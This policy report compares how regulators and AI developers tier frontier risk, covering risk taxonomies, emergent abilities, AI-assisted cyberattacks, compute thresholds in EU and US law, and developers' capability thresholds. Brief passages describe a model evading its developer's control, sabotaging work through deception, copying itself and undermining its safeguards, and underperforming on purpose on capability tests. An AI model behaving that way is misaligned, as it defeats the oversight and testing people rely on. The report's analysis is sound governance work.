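- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could be instantaneous or permanent, with too little warning for developers to react.

The forum finds growing agreement on three groups of risk that meet the criteria: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a system pursuing goals its developers never intended. It reserves "emerging" for risks that developers haven't yet included in their frameworks, and suggests using the four features to decide whether to add them.

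*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, gives more weight to evidence of harm than the other schemes do. It divides the risks of frontier AI into five areas. Three have already caused considerable real-world harm: misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems. The fourth covers effects on society and people's thinking, which are building up gradually in fields such as education and employment. The fifth is catastrophic risks, and nobody understands well what could trigger them. Under this scheme a risk of frontier AI can be thoroughly established, which is difficult to express in the others.

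The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024 with more than 700 risks from earlier taxonomies. It classifies risks by cause and by domain. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The seven domains include misinformation, malicious use, and discrimination and toxicity. This breadth makes the repository useful for checking whether another list has left out a risk. It doesn't label risks as established, emerging or frontier, and neither classification is based on the strength of the evidence of harm, so it can't be used to determine which risks are established.

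### The EU Code's list of systemic risks

The most detailed official list is in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act. In the Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the term for harms that result from widespread use of AI across society, and financial regulators use it for threats to the financial system as a whole.

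Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A risk of any type is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

Six more characteristics count in favour but are not essential under the Code: the risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its number of users, materialise quickly, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate damage. Speed is thus optional under the Code, but it is one of the forum's four features.

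The appendix then specifies four risks that every signatory has to consider:

- CBRN: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
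- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The examples they must draw on include concentration of power and threats to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The appendix lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that could give rise to systemic risk.

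The first essential characteristic, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, makes this narrower than it sounds. It excludes discrimination, for example, if a mediocre model would discriminate as much as the best one. The independent experts who chaired the drafting favour a narrow reading. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties and asked the Commission to say that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

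### Emerging risks and emergent capabilities

An emergent capability is an ability that appears abruptly as developers make models larger or train them with more compute. It differs from an emerging risk, though the two are easy to confuse. A risk can emerge without any new capability, for example if a criminal finds a new use for a two-year-old model. A new capability might also create no significant risk, as when a larger model suddenly becomes good at unscrambling words.

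The term "emergent abilities" became popular after a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, a definition quoted in *Emergence* (2025). In practice, they looked for tasks on which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. Examples in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) include multi-digit arithmetic and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues didn't think every ability develops this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that the term excludes abilities that improve smoothly and those whose improvement researchers could have predicted by extending the trend from smaller models.

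In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has ten digits. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
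| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some claimed jumps in performance disappear when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct piece of text. For example, a score that counts only fully correct answers can stay near zero and then leap suddenly, even though the same models improve steadily in the number of digits they get right.

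The argument continued after the reply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that the smooth curves cover only some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. It also reports another explanation, in which larger models get predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt and at following instructions, and this improvement looks like many separate new abilities.

Other researchers still think some of the jumps reflect real changes inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports jumps in small models and compares them with those seen in the much larger GPT-3. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* also finds results consistent with this idea, but its range of models is too narrow for a definite conclusion. Neither study tested the largest models, so neither is strong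 evidence about them.

The question was still open in 2026. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are and can't yet tell whether better forecasting methods will help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) also treats the suddenness as contested. But the disagreement has narrowed. Hardly anyone denies that all-or-nothing scores can leap, and the dispute is mainly about whether something measurable improves steadily beforehand.

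### What each answer means for warning time

In practice, a tiered scheme depends on how long a developer has between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its arrival. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as developers scale up their models.

If jumps in capability are real and unpredictable, a clean test result on today's model is little evidence that the next one will be safe. Developers would have to prepare safeguards before seeing any sign of danger, test repeatedly during training, and set their thresholds well below the capability level that worries them.

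If the jumps come from the choice of metric, developers can get more warning by tracking a continuous one. In the addition example, a developer who saw the score per digit rise from 50% to 70% would know the model was improving, even though it still got 97% of the answers wrong. The developer would also need to know which small steps make up a dangerous task and how well a model has to perform each of them before the whole task succeeds, which is much harder to work out for a biological weapon than for a sum.

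Harm can increase suddenly even when a metric shows a model improving gradually. An attacker's program either breaks into a computer or fails, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to the victim. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to think developers could forecast such a sudden increase, but society would still experience it as sudden.

Some jumps in capability are also unrelated to model size. Bengio and colleagues describe how models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A developer who had carefully extrapolated from smaller models would have missed this improvement.

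The EU Code takes a middle position. Signatories have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, but they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This seems reasonable as long as nobody treats the estimate as a guarantee of time to prepare.

### Cyberattacks, from forecast to incident reports

AI-assisted cyberattacks show how a risk can change category within a few years. When companies published the first frontier frameworks in late 2023, large-scale AI-assisted attacks were mostly a forecast. As late as June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote only that frontier AI "could potentially enhance" attackers' abilities.

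By the end of 2025, there was evidence that attackers were using AI, but not that this had caused large-scale damage. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states were actively using AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

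In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning that the most advanced AI models could carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems (*Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, 2026). These models could turn a vulnerability into a working attack in minutes or hours, a task that used to take human experts days or weeks.

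The ESRB is mainly concerned about how this affects software fixes. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public, and banks test each fix before installing it to check that it doesn't break something else. If models find many serious flaws at once, a bank has to choose between leaving itself open to attack and installing fixes it hasn't properly tested. Many banks also depend on the same software and suppliers, so they could all face this choice at the same time. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders too, but thinks attackers will probably gain more in the short to medium term.

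The warning was about what models could do, and evidence of actual attacks lagged behind. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Even then, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not observed attackers exploiting flaws at a matching rate.

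Three weeks later, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, often with cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no number of attacks, so the size of the increase is unclear. But the rise had apparently begun before the earlier reports that none was visible. Incident data can lag by weeks or months, so a regulator who waits for it will be late in moving a risk to a higher tier.

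The attacks also differed from the forecast. The frontier frameworks focused on sophisticated attacks that would get past existing defences. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

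It makes sense, then, to treat this as two risks. Simple attacks with cheap models are becoming an established risk, and thresholds for the most advanced models will do little about them because attackers don't need those models. Complex automated attacks on well-defended systems remain a frontier risk. The evidence for them comes mainly from tests, whose results are getting more worrying. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), posted on 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their level of risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) attributes this advice to two models having solved the hardest hacking exercise the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find.

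The simple attacks also show a problem with the forum's idea of marginal risk. In November, AI mostly did not let attackers do anything they couldn't do before, but it clearly let them carry out more attacks. A framework that covers only new kinds of attack would have missed the increase that organisations experienced.

### Which risks belong in a frontier framework

The Frontier Model Forum wants frontier frameworks to cover only extreme risks. Its main argument is that some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, can't be undone, whereas a company can correct an unfair hiring tool after complaints. For irreversible harms, the only useful safeguards are those in place beforehand. These may include a halt to development, which would be excessive for most everyday problems with AI. The forum also argues that countries broadly agree on the extreme risks, while culture affects how people see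 many others. It says many developers manage the remaining risks through separate policies.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that this focus is too narrow. Citing Khlaaf and colleagues (2024), they warn that attention to advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities comes at the expense of existing hazards. They cite Raji and colleagues (2022) on the risks from current models' abilities and limitations. They also fear that a narrow scope lets the industry avoid accountability for effects such as large-scale discrimination and the decline of democratic norms.

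In their November 2024 draft, Raman and colleagues defined intolerable risks from malicious use by capability alone. After a workshop and the second draft of the EU Code, they added harms that build up over time, and came to think that the most probable insidious harms would be the cumulative effects of AI in critical areas of life. Their final list of eight categories includes CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight, as the forum's does, but also manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They propose thresholds for these too, which a later section covers.

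Capability thresholds are based on the assumption that a model becomes more dangerous as it gets better, but a model's limitations can also cause harm. A model may spread falsehoods because it gets facts wrong, or reject good applicants because it judges them badly. Such a model would score low on a test for dangerous abilities and so appear safe.

The forum's velocity requirement also excludes some very large harms by definition. Suppose ten million people a year go through screening tools built on the same model, and the model wrongly rejects one in a hundred. That would be 100,000 wrongful rejections, spread across the year. The total might be severe enough to meet the forum's scale requirement, but the harm would accumulate too gradually to meet the velocity requirement.

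Frontier frameworks may still be the wrong place for these harms. A threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and that may not be possible for discrimination or loss of trust. The harm also depends heavily on how employers, platforms and governments use the model, which its developer can't test before release. Even Raman and colleagues say that AI-generated misinformation, their main example of a severe harm happening now, has arguably not yet become intolerable. If developers had to consider a halt for every serious social problem to which their models contribute, they would probably set the thresholds too high to have any effect.

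A narrow frontier framework is therefore defensible where other rules cover the remaining risks. The EU comes close to this, since its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and education, while the Code covers systemic risks. But the requirements for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, and some harms fall outside both the list and the Code. For example, misinformation from a chatbot that millions of people consult on many subjects may involve neither a listed use nor a capability specific to frontier models. In countries without a use-based law, discrimination can also go unregulated unless general equality law applies.

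Qiao and colleagues suggest matching the response to the way a harm develops. They would set capability thresholds in advance and test before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. They recommend quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate slowly. This approach would address much of the criticism from Raman and colleagues without relying on capability tests to detect discrimination. However, someone would have to do the monitoring, and the developer of a general-purpose model often can't see its effects on individuals, such as applicants turned down for a job.

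## Tiers based on the computing power used in training

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply only to the most advanced general-purpose models, so regulators need a way to identify them, preferably before release. The EU, California and New York all start with training compute, which a developer can forecast before the model can be tested.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The usual estimate of the work involved is

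*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

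6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP for the most advanced models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold. The formula leaves out some operations, such as the extra computation needed for long texts, but this makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25 for the same model, about 6% more.

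Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the active parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active at a time, would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If all its parameters were active, it would need 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Two models of the same size can therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold.

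The other method estimates the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of that speed they actually achieve, which is usually between 20% and 60%. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would cross the EU's threshold in about 18 days and reach Llama's total in about 67.

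Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates but rely mainly on the hardware method, because it reveals less about a model's design. The two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. That doesn't change how Llama 3.1 405B is classified, but a model estimated at 7 × 10^24 by one method could be above the threshold by the other.

Deciding which calculations to include is harder. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments, because these don't change the final model's parameters. They would also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, partly because a developer might generate 100 answers and keep only one, but a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. If a developer combines existing models into one, they would count only the compute of the largest, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP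 each would count as 10^25 FLOP. They admit that this could let a developer hide compute.

### The EU's line for general-purpose models

The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks, which are hard to check. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

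The Commission chose this figure because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. A model of that size would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, according to the formula. The Commission raised the figure after a public consultation. It had decided that the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative because academics and non-profits had built them for research.

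The compute threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it may switch to other criteria.

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

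### The EU's line for systemic risk

The law itself sets the higher threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this figure, and a later section covers the dispute over whether it should.

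The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing power threshold or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think a provider typically knows it will cross the threshold shortly before the main training run, once it has settled the model's design and allocated the chips. In that case, the Commission gets early warning but learns little about the risk, because the model doesn't exist yet.

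The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. It has to provide the evidence, and if the Commission isn't convinced, the model keeps its classification. A provider that notifies before training can't yet show test results, but Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned model with existing ones.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the legal text, include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its performance on tests, and its number of users. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, which matters for AI agents. A provider can ask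 for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the extra duties of testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

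Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The Commission's page for providers explains how to submit a notification but doesn't name any models that providers have notified or the Commission has designated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models, but this isn't a designation. Models above 10^25 FLOP are covered even if the Commission hasn't designated them.

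### The American lines at 10^26

US lawmakers set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 training operations. This figure first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models that exceeded it. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, so a much smaller model could qualify if its subject was sensitive. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

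California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, keeps the same threshold and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

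SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
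- a model evading the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, provided the developer had spent more than $100 million on training compute in total. It also covered some models trained on a larger model's output. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or by a model acting with little human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

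Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's. The amended version uses California's $500 million revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk, and drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

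| Rule | Compute line | Test of the developer's size | Harm it is aimed at | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Threats to national security, the economy, or public health and safety | Revoked in January 2025 |
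| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Same as SB 53 | Due to start in January 2027 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but below the American ones. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American thresholds of 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs would cross the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds in about a year and a half.

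The revenue test spares small companies the most expensive duties, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. Under New York's original cost test, a developer could have crossed the compute threshold and still escaped the law because its training cost too little. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so a run of 10^26 would cost about $70 million. Escaping the law this way would have become easier as chips improved.

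The single-incident rule narrows the American laws further by excluding harms of any total size that build up slowly across many people, such as the 100,000 wrongful job rejections in the previous section's example.

### How well compute tracks capability

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk and can be measured early. Outsiders can also check it, for example from records of how many chips a developer rented.

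Among the 231 language models that Erben and colleagues present, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting text. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks to some extent, but it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. This is a serious weakness if the concern is one particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held, a level of performance that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later, far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

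Whether this makes the threshold too high depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the few most advanced models should rise with the largest training runs. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the second purpose, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. However, a pathogen made with a model's help is just as dangerous even if more advanced models have since come out.

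Through distillation, a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its ability for far less compute. The EU partly addresses this. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the Commission's guidelines count the compute behind the original model as well as the compute used for the distillation. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute the larger model used while producing its answers, which would put many distilled models below the threshold.

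The Commission's approach seems better for tracking capability, but it depends on knowing where the training data came from. A company could collect answers from a rival's model through an ordinary account without disclosing it. Erben and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains a model's output, let alone which model produced it.

**Reasoning at the time of use.** A model can often do better if it works through a problem in more steps or makes several attempts. Suppose it solves a problem 5% of the time, and someone can recognise a correct answer. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

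1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The training compute is the same whether the user makes one attempt or fifty. Erben and colleagues think thresholds for developers shouldn't count the computation used for extra attempts, because it happens after release. This is a reasonable way to count, since no developer can know how much computation its users will buy. But it means a developer's FLOP count is a weaker guide to what people can do with its model than it was when models answered straight away.

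Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can change the model's behaviour with very little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a stage in the training of Tülu 405B, a model based on Llama, that taught it to prefer some answers over others. This stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, which doesn't show that so little training can make a model dangerous. But Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can improve specific abilities much more than the average.

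In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold itself. Fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards would use far less compute.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism but point out that the Commission can designate dangerous models below the compute threshold. Their argument works only if the Commission finds those models. A company has to notify the Commission when its model is above the threshold, but the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice the danger first when a model is below it. This would be hard for a regulator with limited staff to do for distilled and fine-tuned models, which can appear in large numbers.

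### How many models are above the line

The EU Code was drafted with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but each company can have many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used in AI, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Many of its figures are estimates, because developers often don't publish their training compute.

Forecasts for 2026 varied widely. Using Epoch's data, Erben and colleagues projected anywhere from 25 models to hundreds, and the actual count had already passed 25. The Code's chairs also warned of hundreds of such models within a few years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months.

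As the largest training runs keep growing, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are well behind the best. Their providers must then argue for an exception, and the Commission must review their arguments.

### Measuring capability or users instead

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts to study compute and possible alternatives, and its staff published six of the resulting studies in October 2025. The studies don't represent the Commission's position.

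In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose replacing the FLOP count with test results. A regulator would choose a varied set of existing tests in areas such as science questions, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, would then combine each model's results into a single score, using the weights that best capture the differences between models. A model would have high-impact capabilities if it scored at least as well as a reference model chosen by the regulator. A model that did badly on individual tests wouldn't have to take the rest, which would save effort.

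Testing the trained model would account for better algorithms, distillation and fine-tuning. But it would give up the main advantage of compute, since a developer can't run the tests before training. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose, or the test questions could leak into the training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the reference in their example. By late 2026 that would be a very low bar, which supports their advice to update the tests and the reference model every six months.

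A capability test could also replace the EU's lower compute threshold. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing models in four areas: attention and search, understanding and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It would compare the results with human performance and combine them into one measure of generality.

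Whether a model counts as general-purpose can depend on how a regulator combines its scores. Take a model that scores 0.9 in three areas and 0.1 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 0.70, but its geometric mean is 0.52 and its harmonic mean is 0.30, because a single low score pulls these down more. With a pass mark of 0.6, the model would be general-purpose by the first method but not by the other two. Burden and colleagues leave both the formula and the pass mark to regulators.

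Tiers based on compute or capability miss harms that come from a mediocre model with a huge audience. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose counting users. They are mainly concerned with bias, such as a chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question. The effect on one person may be trivial, but across millions it could shift public opinion. They think that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that risks of this kind are almost certainly causing harm already.

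Under this proposal, companies that offer a model to the public or to businesses would report every month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. Companies mostly have these figures already. The regulator would add them up for each model, and the number of users might start to count towards systemic risk once it reached the millions. If a business customer builds a popular app on a model, the app's operator would report its users, so that they don't all count as one.

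The AI Act already considers reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But this is only one criterion for designation, and a widely used but mediocre model still doesn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk well. Röttger and colleagues warn that a test based on reach alone would cover more companies and could draw attention away from the most severe risks.

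One definition of reach covers only people who use a model directly, because almost everyone online encounters AI output in some form. If a recruiter used a model to screen 10,000 applicants, only the recruiter would count.

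## Tiers based on what a model can do

Training compute can be used to flag a model before it exists. After training, the developer can test what the model does. The companies that build the most advanced models base most of their own tiers on such tests and publish these tiers in frontier safety frameworks. Many of these frameworks followed a promise that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

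The score that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU would measure a model's general ability. Frontier frameworks focus on a few specific abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model could write excellent legal briefs and poetry and still be below every threshold in these frameworks.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, describes capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. To set a threshold, developers start with a scenario in which a person or the model itself causes a catastrophe, and ask what currently prevents it. If the obstacle is a skill that few people have, they describe the ability a model would need to supply that skill. They then choose tests for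 the ability and decide which safeguards a model must have once it reaches the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows these steps for biological weapons. The scenario is an attack with a known biological agent by people without state backing. Such attacks are rare partly because most people who might attempt one don't know how. OpenAI therefore sets its lower threshold where a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI measures uplift by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

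OpenAI then runs automated tests that cover five stages of an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. A model that gets that score may go through slower and more expensive checks, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews all the evidence and recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. If it is crossed, the model needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

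The threshold describes how much a model helps a person in a real laboratory, while an automated test mostly measures how well the model answers questions. A model could answer nearly all of them correctly and still fail to get a beginner through the practical work. It could also score badly only because it refuses to answer, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. Four of them closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's features: marginal risk, severity, credibility, and speed or irreversibility. The fifth is that tests can measure the relevant ability.

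That last criterion leaves out some serious dangers. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, for example, partly because nobody can study their development fully without classified information. It lists them for further research, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and to undermine the safeguards placed on it. It is reasonable not to set a threshold that nobody can test, but this means the tiers reflect what developers know how to measure as well as what could do the most damage.

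### The levels in the three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they attach quite different promises to them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe.
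- New types of chemical or biological weapon: the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on a system that has wide access, and that is capable enough of independent action and deception to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: the model can do the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

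The threshold for misaligned AI depends on both a system's abilities and how people use it. A model with no access to anything important might be below the threshold, but the same model would be above it if it wrote most of a company's code and helped train its own successor. Anthropic therefore calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds.

For automated research, Anthropic currently looks only at AI research. Models would meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The threshold would also be met if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If better algorithms and more compute together were worth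 a ninefold increase in scale each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, a finding that a later section examines.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. It doesn't promise to meet the second set alone, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

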